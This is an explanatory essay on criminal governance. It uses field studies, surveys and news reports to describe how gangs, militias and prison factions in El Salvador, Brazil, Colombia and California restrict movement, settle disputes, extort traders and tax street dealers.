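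The fee probably harmed people in gang territory less than the border around them did. *Gangs, labor mobility, and development* (Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi, 2025) compares households on either side of those borders in San Salvador, the capital. After a 1996 law made deportation easier, the United States sent hundreds of gang members back to El Salvador, which was still recovering from civil war. They brought the Californian practice of marking out territory, and many of the boundaries in San Salvador followed major roads.

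By 2019, households inside gang territory earned about US$350 a month less than households 50 metres away on the other side of the boundary, in a sample where the average was US$625. Residents inside were also 12 percentage points less likely to work for a firm with at least 100 employees. The 1992 census, taken before the gangs arrived, shows no such gaps, which is good evidence that the gangs caused them.

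Extortion does not explain the difference, because people and businesses on both sides were equally exposed to it. Gang members regularly raided neighbouring streets and collected there too. Schools and hospitals were also about equally good on both sides.

The two sides of the border differed most in where people could go. Gangs posted lookouts, some barely eight years old, who checked the address on the identity card of anyone entering or leaving. About 55% of workers just inside the border had jobs in gang territory, compared with 6% just outside. In mobile phone data from early 2022, people on both sides travelled about the same distance from home during the day, but those inside spent far more of that time in gang areas. Most of the large, well-paying firms were outside those areas.

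Melnikov and colleagues tested several other explanations. They estimate that selective migration, such as richer families moving out, explains at most 14% of the gaps, and the gap was much the same among the 77% of respondents who had always lived in the same place. Women lost just as much as men, whereas men should have lost more if employers were avoiding applicants from gang areas, because men are more likely to belong to gangs. The income gap was about 40% smaller for residents who worked outside gang territory, although they may have been better placed to begin with.

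The gangs gave these residents few services in return, and no more inside the border than outside. For safety reasons the interviewers could not ask about gangs directly, so this finding comes from more general questions about who solves problems in the neighbourhood. It fits with the gangs' poverty, as an ordinary member earned at most US$15 a week. The state went on providing schools and clinics, partly because politicians needed the gangs' permission to campaign. The gangs let public workers in because their own members used the services, and because better roads brought more trucks that they could charge fees.

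A gang can settle in one place and still have good reasons to keep its neighbours poor, although Olson argued that a settled bandit should want the people he taxes to earn more. The Salvadoran gangs stayed in the same neighbourhoods for 20 years, until the mass arrests of 2022, and kept residents away from better jobs. Closing the borders of their territory protected them from informers and rivals, and they lost little when residents earned less because they also collected money elsewhere.

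### Militias and the sale of everyday goods

Rio's militias charge residents for security and use their control of a neighbourhood to dominate its markets, including those for utilities, transport, internet access and small loans (Pope and Sampaio 2024, *Coercive Brokers*). A household that needs a gas cylinder then has little choice about whom to buy it from, so it can be paying the militia without receiving a demand for money.

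The transport business grew out of cuts to public bus services in the 1980s, which led residents to rely on informal vans. The drivers hired local vigilantes to guard the stops and ride in the vehicles. At first the guards provided a real service, but rival groups then fought over the routes, which favoured whoever had the most force. Similar shortages of housing and utilities gave militias other markets to enter.

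Militias go furthest beyond Medellín's combos in housing. They seize land, some of it in protected areas, divide it up, and sell or rent out homes on it. They took over residents' associations, which handle the paperwork that illegal building requires. Between 2016 and 2020, large residential projects on the city's outskirts increased fivefold. Militias have also moved into public housing. The newspaper *Extra* counted 674 reports of criminal groups on estates from the federal programme Minha Casa, Minha Vida (My House, My Life), across 19 municipalities in the state of Rio. Many owners there faced threats or expulsion from homes the government had helped them buy.

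Militias therefore supply things that residents want, and Pope and Sampaio describe them as brokers between residents, the market and the state. But people who rent or buy from a militia cannot go to court if it cheats them, and they may lose their homes if the state enforces the law. Unlike a fee of US$1 a week, that risk could give even residents who hate the militia a reason to side with it against an inspector.

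The Comando Vermelho has traditionally left most of these markets alone. Olliveira (2026), in *O crime aprendeu a governar. E agora, Lula?*, argues that it is now copying the militias across Brazil. Her main example is Banabuiú, a town of about 17,000 people in the dry interior of the north-eastern state of Ceará. On 19 October 2026 the group circulated what it called an *edital* (an official public notice), demanding between R$200 and R$750 a week from anyone selling mineral water. Even the lower figure is many times what a typical Medellín business pays.

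Rodrigues (2026) confirmed the main facts for Brazil's public news agency in *Forças do Ceará intervêm para garantir água após ameaça de facção*. Men who identified themselves as Comando Vermelho told shopkeepers that they had to pay for the group's permission to sell water. Frightened shopkeepers stopped selling it. A local school suspended classes because it had no water, according to Olliveira. From 30 October, military police escorted staff of the state water company as they brought large bottles from suppliers to the town, where residents queued in the church square.

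The town hall said water deliveries returned to normal on 4 November (Diário do Nordeste, *Entrega de garrafões de água é normalizada em Banabuiú após ameaças*, 2026). By the next day, police had arrested ten suspects and believed that the men who gave the orders were hiding in Rio (Diário do Nordeste, *Sobe para 10 o número de presos por proibir venda de água*, 2026). Police had made 13 arrests by 13 November (Jornal de Brasília, *Polícia do Ceará prende irmãos por extorsão a comerciantes de água*, 2026).

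The sellers in Banabuiú paid only for permission to trade, so this was extortion rather than a protection service. The scheme also attracted attention, because cutting off the town's drinking water brought in the state's police and its water company within two weeks.

The arrests did not end the practice. According to Diário do Nordeste's *Como funcionava o esquema e quem são os presos por cobrar pedágio* (2026), the group was demanding payment from water sellers in part of Fortaleza, the state capital, from 2 November, while police were still escorting water in Banabuiú. Olliveira lists other cases from the same weeks. In Groaíras, also in Ceará, police arrested three men who had painted a message on an internet company's wall giving it 24 hours to leave town. In Rio, prosecutors charged 12 alleged members with using threats to control gas sales in poor communities, and the authorities froze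 more than R$327 million. In Mato Grosso, in the west, police arrested a man on suspicion of collecting a "security fee" from shopkeepers since June.

Cases from three states within a few weeks suggest a pattern, but they do not show how common it is or whether one leadership directs it. Olliveira also notes that recorded extortion in Ceará rose from 273 cases in 2016 to almost 1,400 in 2025. Part of that rise could come from victims reporting more, and some cases may not involve factions. Brazilian lawmakers treat the problem as a distinct one, and under a law that took effect in 2026, anyone who uses violence to control trade or services in an area faces 20 to 40 years in prison.

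### Food parcels, a hospital and street parties

Criminal groups also give aid to residents. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, videos and photographs showed people who appeared to be cartel members handing out food packages in about a dozen Mexican states, according to Fox News' *Mexico's cartels hand out coronavirus aid to try boosting support*. The packages carried the groups' logos, and in some videos heavily armed men handed them out from military-style trucks. Felbab-Brown, in *Mexican cartels are providing COVID-19 assistance*, names the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels, Los Viagras, the Gulf Cartel and some Zetas splinter groups among those involved.

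The aid went mostly to poor people who had lost income and lived where a group operated or wanted to operate. Small Wars Journal, citing official reports, noted that La Familia Michoacana gave parcels in three municipalities in the south of the State of Mexico and in parts of Arcelia, in neighbouring Guerrero. In Cape Town, rival gangs called a truce and also handed out food.

The parcels typically held basic groceries. Photographs of a queue cannot show how many families received a parcel or whether the group came back, and a gang that wanted publicity would film its best day. One delivery is therefore weaker evidence that a cartel was looking after a town than a combo's weekly visits are that it charges a fee.

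The logos suggest that the groups wanted credit. One analyst told DW that cartels short of money found food parcels a better way to strengthen their support than a costly turf war. José Reveles, a journalist who covers the drug trade, called the aid propaganda and argued that generosity and violence both served to show who was present in a contested area. These are informed guesses about motives, plausible partly because a food parcel costs much less than a fight. They do not show whether anyone who ate the food became more willing to help the cartel.

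The Jalisco cartel went further in the village of El Alcihuatl, where it commissioned a private hospital. Mexico Business News, summarising a University of San Diego report, says the hospital was for the cartel's leader, his bodyguards and local people. Villagers may have gained a great deal from it, but the leader needed it anyway, because he was a wanted man and could not safely use an ordinary hospital. Melnikov and colleagues suggest that groups are more likely to provide public services when they are rich and the government is absent, as is sometimes the case with drug cartels in rural areas. Neither condition held for the gangs of San Salvador.

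Jamaica's dons have a reputation for helping residents with school costs and funerals and for holding street dances, and drug gangs in Rio's favelas often sponsor funk parties. These parties are popular with young people, but they also bring in customers for drugs and drink, so they may cost the gang little or even make it money. Gangs don't pay for all of the aid themselves. Pope and Sampaio write that local strongmen in Rio promise votes to politicians in return for favours such as a paved road or money for residents' funerals. Residents may then thank the strongman for something that taxpayers funded.

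In preliminary findings posted by EGAP, a research network on governance, areas with more criminal organisations had more loans and grocery handouts but no more physical violence. The researchers warn that the number of groups may be a bad measure of how violently they compete. Loans are also an odd kind of aid, since the borrower has to repay them, and in Medellín individual combo members lend money as a business. The study also found that the groups' methods had almost no effect on how much people trusted state institutions. Trust in the state is only an indirect sign of loyalty to a gang, because someone can be grateful for groceries without thinking any worse of the police.

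## Rules, disputes and punishments in gang-run neighbourhoods

People who have never taken a food parcel from a gang may still ask it to settle a quarrel. In the Medellín neighbourhood where the combo fines people for stealing plants, a community leader told Blattman and colleagues that such thefts are common. A woman whose plants are stolen can complain to the state or to the combo. Each of the city's 16 districts has offices where officials settle disputes between neighbours, and two police officers on motorbikes patrol each small area at all hours. To reach the combo, she only has to find a member.

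If she goes to the combo, its members hold what another community leader called "a kind of trial". They decide who is at fault and set the fine according to what the thief took. The combo keeps the money, so the people judging the case have a financial reason to find someone guilty.

The combo also decides how much evidence it needs. Its members have probably known both neighbours for years, which helps them work out who is lying, but they may like one neighbour better. The loser has no higher court to turn to, though she could still take the matter to the city at the risk of annoying the combo. Most combos choose their own leaders, and residents have few ways to influence how a combo makes or enforces its rules.

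Residents' complaints go further up the ranks in Complexo da Maré, a group of 15 favelas and housing estates in Rio with about 140,000 residents. The political scientist Nicholas Barnes lived there for 18 months from June 2013. In the introduction to his book *Inside Criminalized Governance* (2025), he describes a gang member he calls Severino, who helped to manage crack sales and spent most days on the same street corner. An elderly man asked Severino for help buying medicine, and a woman wanted him to resolve a dispute with her husband. Severino gave out small sums, told people whom to see, and passed the most serious problems up the chain of command. The gang's leader, the *dono*, rules on some disputes himself. Barnes also found that some gangs handed cases over to the local residents' association. These procedures are less formal than the trials that the PCC holds in São Paulo.

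### Seventeen common problems in Medellín

In a 2019 survey, Blattman and colleagues scored how often the state and the local combo stepped in on 17 problems, where 0 means never, 0.33 occasionally, 0.66 frequently and 1 always. The state averaged 0.41 and the combo 0.34. This suggests that most combos play a smaller role than one member claimed when he told the researchers that his neighbourhood would be "in disarray" without his group.

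| Problem | State | Combo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is making noise | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Home improvements affect neighbours | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Domestic violence | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Two drunks fight in the street | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Someone disturbs a business | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Reacting to a robbery (businesses) | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Preventing a theft (businesses) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Robberies of local businesses | 0.42 | 0.35 |
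| People smoke marijuana near children | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Theft of a car or motorbike | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Someone threatens someone else | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Reacting to a robbery (households) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| A mugging in the street | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Preventing a theft (households) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Children fight in the street | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Someone will not pay a debt (businesses) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
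| Someone refuses to pay a big debt (households) | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The combo leads on five of the 17 problems, but only household debts show a wide gap, 0.39 against 0.22. Someone who has lent a neighbour money without paperwork has little evidence to show an official but can pay the combo to threaten the borrower. Some of the debts the combo pursues may be owed to its own members, who lend money on the side, and a resident who sees them chasing a debtor may not know whose money it is.

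Combos step in most often over robbery, theft and threats, where a reputation for violence helps. They step in least over noise, and they rarely stop people from smoking marijuana near children, perhaps because they sell it.

Neighbourhoods vary widely around these averages. In 31% of them, residents said the combo stepped in more often than the state. In others, the combo is present but has chosen to do little. The scores measure only how often somebody intervened, so a fair settlement counts the same as a beating.

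The combo is more accessible than the state in both ease of contact (0.58 against 0.45) and speed of response (0.54 against 0.38). It is always around and often knows more than officials do about the people involved. It can also use force in ways the state cannot. For example, if some residents want a violent husband out of the neighbourhood, a combo can expel him at once without proving anything to a judge.

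The same freedom makes combos bad judges. Some openly favour whoever hired them or has the closest ties to them. A poor tenant in a dispute with a combo leader's cousin would do better at the city's office, even if she had to wait for it to open. Blattman and colleagues looked for cases in which combos and the state worked together, such as a combo catching a thief and the state prosecuting him, and found none. Anyone a combo accuses therefore has to rely on its judgement.

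### What gangs forbid

Gangs seldom write their rules down. Barnes had to learn Maré's slowly, with help from people who had grown up there, because residents often left them unspoken. The commonest rules, in Maré and elsewhere, cover these areas:

- **Theft.** Gangs ban stealing inside their own territory. They may not care what their members or neighbours steal elsewhere.
- **Fighting.** Residents may not fight each other.
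- **Domestic and sexual violence.** Maré's gangs forbid both.
- **Talking to the police.** Corredor-Garcia, who reviewed Barnes's book, notes that residents of Rio's favelas know this rule as the law of silence.
- **Movement.** Lookouts watch every entrance to Maré's gang territories, as they did in San Salvador. Gang members stop men more often than women, because they are more likely to take a man for a rival or a policeman.
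- **Clothing.** Some groups regulate dress and hairstyles. Comando Vermelho means Red Command, and in a rival's streets red clothes can attract suspicion.

Most residents presumably want the bans on theft and violence, and Barnes found that some supported harsh punishments for breaking them. But the ban on talking to the police makes the other rules more dangerous, because it leaves the gang as the only judge. In Medellín, the state still steps in over domestic violence more often than the combo does, and the city has offices for family problems. Where a gang enforces silence, a woman whose husband beats her may have to ask the gang for help, and if he is a member she may have nobody to ask.

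At least one Medellín combo fines both sides of a fight, which saves it the trouble of finding out who started it. This can harm women, because a woman whose husband attacks her may have to pay too, which gives her a good reason to keep quiet. Barnes also records that Maré's third gang, Terceiro Comando Puro, punished women during the years when it fought and defeated a neighbouring gang.

Barnes documents expulsions and executions as well as lesser punishments. Someone a gang expels may lose their home and livelihood in a day, with no way to sell the house. Residents report gangs through an anonymous hotline, so a gang rarely knows who informed on it. Barnes found that gossip and rumour about crime spread quickly through Maré. He checked what people told him against other interviews, newspapers and official reports, but a gang hunting for an informer may act on rumour alone.

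Borders between armed groups keep law-abiding residents away from services they need. Ribeiro, Soares and Krenzinger (2022), in *Types of Criminal Governance*, report on a 2019 household survey that divided Maré into two gang areas and one militia area, with residents of similar age, race, education and income. In the gang areas, 65% and 57% of adults said that violence had restricted their access to public facilities in the past year, compared with 4% in the militia area. Maré has 50 public schools and eight health units, but people who are afraid to enter another group's territory cannot easily use the ones there. About a third of adults in the gang areas were often afraid to say what they thought, compared with 22% in the militia area.

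Gangs did not cause all of this harm. The survey did not record whether police or criminals were responsible for each incident, and residents of the gang areas also live with police raids. The police carried out 16 operations in Maré in 2018, none of them in the two places under militia control. Nearly half of adults in the gang areas had been caught in the middle of a shooting in the past year, compared with 5% in the militia area. Some of that difference must come from where the police choose to carry out operations.

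### Why some gangs are harsher than others

Maré's gangs had similar rules but enforced them very differently. In *Criminalized Governance*, Barnes (2025) sorts gangs into four types by how much coercion they use and whether they respond when residents ask for benefits. Coercion covers armed presence on the streets, surveillance and punishment. Benefits include settling disputes, economic help and entertainment such as parties. He adds a fifth type, disorder, in which a gang preys on residents with no limits on its violence, and he does not regard this as governing.

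Barnes traces these differences to two threats. A rival gang is the more serious, because if it wins, its members will kill or drive out the losers and their families. A gang under attack therefore stops caring how residents feel. It threatens or expels anyone who seems out of place and publicly punishes people it suspects of betrayal. When a rival is nearby but not attacking, the gang still guards its borders and punishes disloyalty, but avoids the worst violence. When no rival is within reach, it can relax these controls.

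Police raids are less dangerous to a gang than attacks by rivals, because the police leave afterwards and do not want its drug trade. Members can hide among residents until the police go, provided that nobody informs on them. Informing to a rival gang is difficult and risky, but anyone can phone a police hotline. Punishing people at random will only provoke more calls. Barnes argues that frequent raids therefore push a gang to settle disputes, help residents financially and hold parties. A gang that has bribed the police needs residents less and does less for them.

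| Type | Coercion | Responds to residents | When Barnes expects it | Case in Maré |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social bandit | Low | Yes | No rival threat, frequent raids | Parque União for most of three decades |
| Benevolent dictator | High | Yes | Rival nearby, frequent raids | Nova Holanda, 1994–99 and 2009–14 |
| Tyrant | High | No | Rival nearby, few raids | Terceiro Comando Puro, around 2009 |
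| Laissez-faire | Low | Little or not at all | No rival threat, few raids | Terceiro Comando Puro, later, until 2014 |
| Disorder | Extreme | Not governing | Open war with a rival | Nova Holanda, 1999–2004 |

Barnes's account, unlike the Medellín model, includes rival gangs. It suggests that a gang at war will mostly stop governing, even though it needs residents to watch for strangers.

His categories are harder to separate in practice than in the table. He counts settling a dispute as a benefit and punishment as coercion, but a gang that expels a violent husband does both at once. The wife may see the gang as a benevolent dictator, while the husband may see it as a tyrant.

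### Three gangs in Maré

The best evidence that rivals matter comes from two neighbouring gangs that both belong to the Comando Vermelho. A bridge connects their territories, Nova Holanda and Parque União, and the police raided both. But Nova Holanda also borders the territory of Terceiro Comando Puro, the Comando Vermelho's main rival.

Barnes's chapter *Comando Vermelho of Nova Holanda* (2025) describes four phases of the gang's rule there. The dates come from Small Wars Journal's *SWJ El Centro Book Review* (2025). From 1994 to 1999, the gang combined harsh control with real help for residents. It then fought its rival until 2004 and was also extremely violent towards residents. After the war it became much gentler, and it kept helping them because the raids continued. When the rival grew stronger again in 2009, the gang returned to harsh control but kept helping residents.

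Over the bridge in Parque União, the gang faced no rival actively trying to take its territory. Barnes (2025), in *Comando Vermelho of Parque União*, reports that the gang used little coercion and provided substantial benefits for more than three decades, apart from a few years around 2000. The two gangs belonged to the same faction, so the faction's rules cannot explain the difference. In Rio, each gang's leader decides how it governs.

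Terceiro Comando Puro ruled ten neighbourhoods with about 68,000 residents. Barnes (2025), in *Terceiro Comando (Puro) of Complexo da Maré*, describes the gang collaborating closely with the police, especially after 2009. With its local rival defeated and the police on good terms with it, the gang eventually used less force and did less for residents. The exact sequence is less clear, because the Small Wars Journal review describes the gang as both harsher and more generous when it first expanded, while Barnes classes it as a tyrant and then as laissez-faire.

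Barnes had unusually good access. He interviewed 206 people, including 73 current or former gang members and 73 community leaders, and he used newspapers and anonymous hotline reports for the years before he arrived. But he developed his explanation from the same gangs he uses to illustrate it, so its close fit to them is not an independent test. He also leaves the drug trade out of the theory, although Blattman and colleagues think drug income determines whether police pressure makes a gang govern at all.

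The Brazilian army's occupation of all of Maré, which began in April 2014 with 2,500 troops and lasted 15 months, was closer to a test. Barnes (2019), in *Military Occupation and Criminal Governance in Rio de Janeiro*, found that all three gangs changed how they sold drugs, but only Terceiro Comando Puro rearmed completely and confronted the soldiers. It was also facing invasions by its old local rival, as the theory would suggest. The gang in Nova Holanda became less coercive. The Parque União gang fits less well, because Barnes classes it as laissez-faire during the occupation, and he expects that type where enforcement is light. This may be because no gang could do much for residents with soldiers on patrol around the clock.

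In 2009 Terceiro Comando Puro took Maré's southern housing estates from a rival gang of the Amigos dos Amigos faction, which had held them since 2002. Barnes notes that the losing gang lacked residents' support, but the attackers also had help from the police and from leaders newly out of prison, and the defenders had disputes among themselves. Any of these could have been enough, so the takeover doesn't show that residents' loyalty decides who wins. Residents also had good reason not to take sides openly. After the takeover the winners set about removing anyone connected with the old gang, and some residents fled while others denounced their neighbours.

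## Prison gangs and the PCC: how rule in prison reaches the street

Maré's gangs hold their territory with lookouts and armed men who live there. A prison gang can govern streets even when its leaders have been locked up for years and may never be released. Many of the people who sell drugs on those streets expect to go to prison, where the gang's members could punish them. That threat works only if the gang already runs the prison.

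### Rules that guards do not supply

In 2012 the researcher Marcelo Bergman asked the head of a Latin American prison system for permission to survey inmates. The director had no objection, but told him to ask the gang leaders in each unit. The director said that he controlled what happened outside the bars, and that no prisoner would answer without the leaders' consent. The leaders agreed and the survey went well. Bergman (2022) recalls this in *El gobierno criminal en el encierro y desde las cárceles*, where he argues that directors of large prisons in the region care most about keeping order, so they make deals with the men who can deliver it.

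In *Covenants without the Sword*, the political economist David Skarbek (2016) examines why prisoners need rules. They live at close quarters with people who may hurt them, and they have to share telephones and exercise yards and put up with each other's noise and smells. They also trade in drugs and alcohol, and no guard will help them collect a debt. A Brazilian prisoner said he had "no judge to complain to" if a customer did not pay for crack.

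The less officials do, the more prisoners have to organise for themselves. At one Brazilian prison, five officers looked after 4,200 inmates. In a Brazilian lock-up that the criminologist Sacha Darke studied, about 45 inmate trustees cooked, cleaned, searched for contraband and escorted other prisoners in handcuffs. When the director was away, prisoners' representatives carried the keys to the cellblock.

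Norwegian prisons hold 88 people on average, with about one member of staff for every inmate, and prisoners there hardly organise. At one of them, Kollen, men smuggled part of their prescribed opioid tablets out of the treatment room and shared them with others, who were expected to share theirs in return. Nobody ran up drug debts that someone would have to collect.

### When a prison outgrows its code

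California had prisons for more than a century before it had prison gangs. Until the 1960s, its inmates followed an unwritten convict code against lying, stealing and leaving debts unpaid. Nobody was in charge of the code, but other prisoners might gossip about a man who broke it, shun him or beat him up. This works when a prison is small enough for inmates to know one another by reputation.

California held a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006, when its prisons averaged 5,200 people each. Prisoners also moved between prisons, so a man could cheat people who had never heard of him. In the interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek describes large increases in killings, stabbings and riots in the 1950s and 1960s, and says the first gangs formed in those years for protection. The prison population had also become more diverse. Skarbek expects ethnic differences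 to matter little in a small prison, but to make it harder for prisoners in a large one to agree on rules and enforce them informally.

Gangs dealt with the problem of strangers by making each group responsible for its members. Almost everyone entering a men's prison in California must now align with a racially segregated group. If a man cannot pay a drug debt, his group may pay it, make him work it off, or beat him badly enough to satisfy the gang he owes. Other prisoners need to know only which group he belongs to and whether that group keeps its word. Skarbek thinks this is why California's prisons are more segregated now than in the 1940s, because prisoners can quickly tell from race which group is responsible for a stranger.

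Gang leaders keep order because it pays. When a fight spreads, officials lock down whole blocks and drug sales stop. One former prisoner told the criminologist Rebecca Trammell that he had handed over one of his own men for a beating because a fight between the groups would have been "bad for business and bad for us."

If size matters, inmates in small prisons should still rely on reputation to keep order. English prisons held about 710 people on average in 2015, and the largest was smaller than the smallest men's prison in California. The sociologist Coretta Phillips interviewed 110 inmates at two English prisons and found nothing like a Californian gang. California's women's prisons held about 5,400 inmates in 2015, compared with more than 127,000 men, and they had no gangs either. Many of the women form small "families" in which older inmates mentor and discipline newcomers.

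These comparisons support the theory but cannot separate the effect of size from other differences. England tries to jail people near home, so prisoners often know each other before they arrive, which would help reputation work even in a large prison. Women are also less violent than men. Prisons with little official control do not always produce ruling gangs. San Pedro, a Bolivian prison with about 1,500 inmates and almost no official government, has none. Its inmates buy and sell their cells with title deeds and elect representatives for each of eight housing sections. Skarbek reads San Pedro as support for his view that people govern when they have something to gain, because better rules raise the price of a cell.

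Skarbek says he cannot do causal inference on this subject, since nobody can assign prisoners to gangs at random. He also does not know how much of the fall in American prison violence since the 1970s gangs caused, because prison management improved over the same years. He does make a prediction that a government could test, which is that California's gangs would become much weaker if the state built another 100 prisons and spread its inmates among them.

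### The Mexican Mafia's tax

The Mexican Mafia has perhaps 150 to 300 full members, yet it taxes hundreds of street gangs in Southern California at 10% to 30% of their revenue, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Mexican Mafia* (2011), a blog post about Skarbek's research. Many of those gangs are larger than the Mexican Mafia.

Skarbek (2011), in *Governance and Prison Gangs*, traces this power to the county jails, where the gang has substantial control over inmates. A Hispanic dealer in Los Angeles who expects to be arrested sooner or later pays the gang so that he will be safe in jail. A former drug boss in Rio similarly told Benjamin Lessing that whatever you do outside, "on the inside you'll have to answer for it."

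The gang imposed the tax openly. In September 1993, its leaders called California's Hispanic street gangs to mass public meetings and announced new rules, as Lessing (2016) recounts in *Counterproductive Punishment*. The gangs had to be loyal to the Mexican Mafia, pay it a share of their drug profits and stop drive-by shootings. (One researcher dates this to 1992.)

Skarbek finds that, in return for payment, the Mexican Mafia enforces deals between street gangs, protects their property and settles their disputes, because it earns more when the drug trade runs smoothly. His evidence comes from federal indictments and other legal documents, which are good sources on who collected money and who got hurt. But prosecutors have little reason to record whether the dealers thought the service was worth the price.

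The arrangement has lasted. Michael Lerma, a Mexican Mafia member, controlled and extorted street gangs around Pomona, east of Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Pomona Gang Members and Mexican Mafia Associates Sentenced to Life*. A federal judge sentenced him to life in prison for crimes that included the murder of a fellow federal inmate in 2020.

In April 2026, federal authorities arrested more members and associates in California. Prosecutors allege that one leader ran the gang's business from a state prison cell for almost two years using contraband mobile phones, PBS reported. The main indictment charges 40 people and alleges that the gang taxed illegal gambling businesses and provided security for them. The defendants are innocent until proven guilty (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). In a March 2026 case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a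 Mexican Mafia member in a California prison had ultimate control of the 18th Street gang, which collected taxes in Los Angeles.

Race limits how far a prison gang's rule can spread on the street. American prison gangs recruit along racial lines and generally govern only street gangs of their own ethnicity, so the Mexican Mafia has little hold over a Black dealer. Brazil's prison gangs are racially mixed, so one of them can dominate a whole city or state.

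### Why more arrests can help the gang

The threat of prison comes from the state, so a police crackdown can raise the tax that a prison gang is able to collect. Lessing shows this with a simple model.

Suppose that the gang has no power outside prison, and that a dealer's risk of jail, π, is the same whether he pays or not. Let j be how bad prison is, measured in money, for someone without the gang's help. The gang divides this by α for dealers in good standing and adds a punishment, γ, for those who refused to pay. A dealer who pays expects prison to cost him πj/α, plus the tax. One who refuses expects it to cost him π(j + γ). The highest tax he will accept is the difference:

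τ* = π(j + γ − j/α)

If j is 100, γ is 20 and the gang makes prison half as bad (α = 2), the part in brackets is 70. With a 30% risk of jail, the gang can charge up to 21. If the police double the risk to 60%, it can charge up to 42. If overcrowding also raises j to 150, the limit rises to 57.

In the full model, the gang can also help or hurt dealers on the street. A dealer earns y without the gang and βy with its help, and the gang can impose a punishment, δ, on anyone who refuses to pay. Obeying the gang may also mean taking risks, so obedient dealers have their own risk of jail, written π̃. Then

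τ* = (1 − π̃)βy − π̃j/α − (1 − π)(y − δ) + π(j + γ)

A crackdown raises both risks. It lowers the tax only if the increase in π̃, divided by the increase in π, is greater than

(j + y + γ − δ) / (j/α + βy)

With the first set of numbers, an income of 100 and no gang power on the street (β = 1, δ = 0), the ratio is 220/150, or about 1.5. For every percentage point the police add to the risk for dealers who defy the gang, they have to add about 1.5 points for those who obey it. This is hard because the police rarely know which dealers are paying.

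The result changes for a gang whose strength is on the street. If it can impose a punishment of 100 there, the threshold falls to 0.8, and a crackdown that hits everyone equally weakens the gang because jail takes dealers out of its reach. Lessing suggests defining a prison gang as one that such a crackdown strengthens, and a street gang as one that it weakens.

He also concludes that shorter sentences can offset the effect of more arrests, because they reduce j. Punishment that is likely but brief gives the gang less to offer.

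The same reasoning applies to recruits. During attacks in São Paulo in 2006, the PCC had young men who were not members throw bombs and set fires. Lessing was told that refusing probably carried no penalty and that the reward was protection in prison. In the model, this offer attracts people only if α is greater than π̃/π. If throwing a bomb triples a young man's chance of going to prison, the gang has to make prison less than a third as bad for him. An untargeted crackdown deters some people from crime altogether but makes the offer more attractive, so crime can fall while the gang grows stronger.

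Lessing compares the prediction with four places.

| Place | Growth in prison population | Prisoners per bed | Sign of gang power outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 6.5 times, 1980–2002 | 1.96 (2007) | Tax on street gangs, 1993 |
| São Paulo | 8.1 times, 1990–2012 | 1.87 (2012) | Attacks across the city, 2006 |
| El Salvador | 5.1 times, 1992–2012 | 3.25 (2012) | Threats that stopped the capital's buses for three days, 2010 |
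| Nicaragua | 2.6 times, 1992–2012 | 1.28 (2010) | None known |

In the first three places, police made little distinction between gang members and other young people in poor areas. Nicaragua concentrated on the most violent groups and put other young people in community programmes. It also received far fewer gang members deported from the United States, so its policy was not the only difference.

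Gangs with power outside prison might have caused the arrests instead. Lessing replies that imprisonment started rising many years before the first clear signs of that power. This is a reasonable answer, but gangs hide what they do and officials often deny it, so those signs could have appeared some time after the gangs gained power. He chose the three main cases because their gangs had become powerful, and he says a proper test would need better data.

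### From Carandiru to the whole state

In 1992, military police killed 111 prisoners, most of them defenceless, after a riot at Carandiru prison in São Paulo. The state sent some of the survivors to a harsh maximum-security prison run by Carandiru's former warden, where they founded the PCC in 1993. In its founding statute, quoted in Lessing and Denyer Willis's *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, the PCC told prisoners to stay "united and organized to avoid a similar or worse massacre".

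The PCC killed its rivals and then imposed rules that many inmates welcomed. It banned theft, rape, crack use and unauthorised violence. It gave food, medicine and soap to the poorest prisoners and bargained with officials over family visits. It also kept up the supply of drugs and phones.

Officials tried to break up the PCC by moving its leaders to other prisons, but the leaders organised wherever they arrived. Macaulay (2017), in *The Policy Challenges of Informal Prisoner Governance*, notes that the authorities could contain these men only with the kind of regime that had created the grievance. Transfers across state lines later helped spread the PCC to the rest of Brazil.

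São Paulo state officials denied that the PCC existed until 2001, when about 28,000 prisoners rebelled at the same time in around 30 prisons. The next year, officials declared it "a failed and dismantled organization". The state's prison population then doubled in four years. In May 2006, the PCC started riots in about 90 prisons and attacked police, buses and banks on the streets. The city of São Paulo came to a standstill for four days, until officials met the faction's leader.

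That leader, known as Marcola, had taken over in an internal coup in 2002. He said the founders were having 80 or 90 inmates killed each year. He replaced their command with committees and unpaid posts that members hold in rotation. This makes the group hard to disable by removing its leaders, since someone else can take over the post of anyone the police arrest or transfer. Marcola has also claimed that he stopped being the leader when he shared out power, but as a prisoner he has a reason to tell the authorities this.

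### Drugs on credit in 89 municipalities

The best evidence of how the PCC works comes from its own files. In 2012, police arrested one of its bookkeepers and one of its disciplinarians and seized their computer files and a notebook. A state official later gave unsolicited copies to Graham Denyer Willis, then a graduate student. The files cover the interior of São Paulo state, mostly between September 2011 and October 2012, and include dozens of music files probably meant to mislead investigators.

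Lessing and Denyer Willis matched the files to press reports of arrests, court descriptions of a larger seizure, and the dates the computers had recorded, so forgery seems unlikely. But the files cover one region for about a year and leave out Greater São Paulo, the PCC's core market.

Over five months, the PCC gave dealers 550 kg of crack and 90 kg of powder cocaine on credit. The files list about 500 dealers in 89 municipalities. The number is approximate because the bookkeepers used nicknames, and some dealers may have shared the same one. Lessing and Denyer Willis value the credit at about US$3.2 million, though the prices they report give a total of about US$2.7 million.

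Dealers did not have to be PCC members, and most took half a kilo or less at a time. Larger towns had more dealers rather than bigger ones, so the PCC does not seem to have been reserving territory for anyone. In Rio, by contrast, each Comando Vermelho boss has a local monopoly and pays his own staff. The PCC's system costs less to defend, but it relies on hundreds of scattered people to pay their debts.

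The PCC bought crack at R$6,500 a kilo and sold it to dealers on credit for R$8,500. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that between 14% and 27% of the debt went unpaid. The PCC would lose money if more than 23.5% went unpaid. Most of the estimates are below that, so the business probably made money, but not much. It would clear R$810 a kilo at a default rate of 14% and lose R$295 at 27%.

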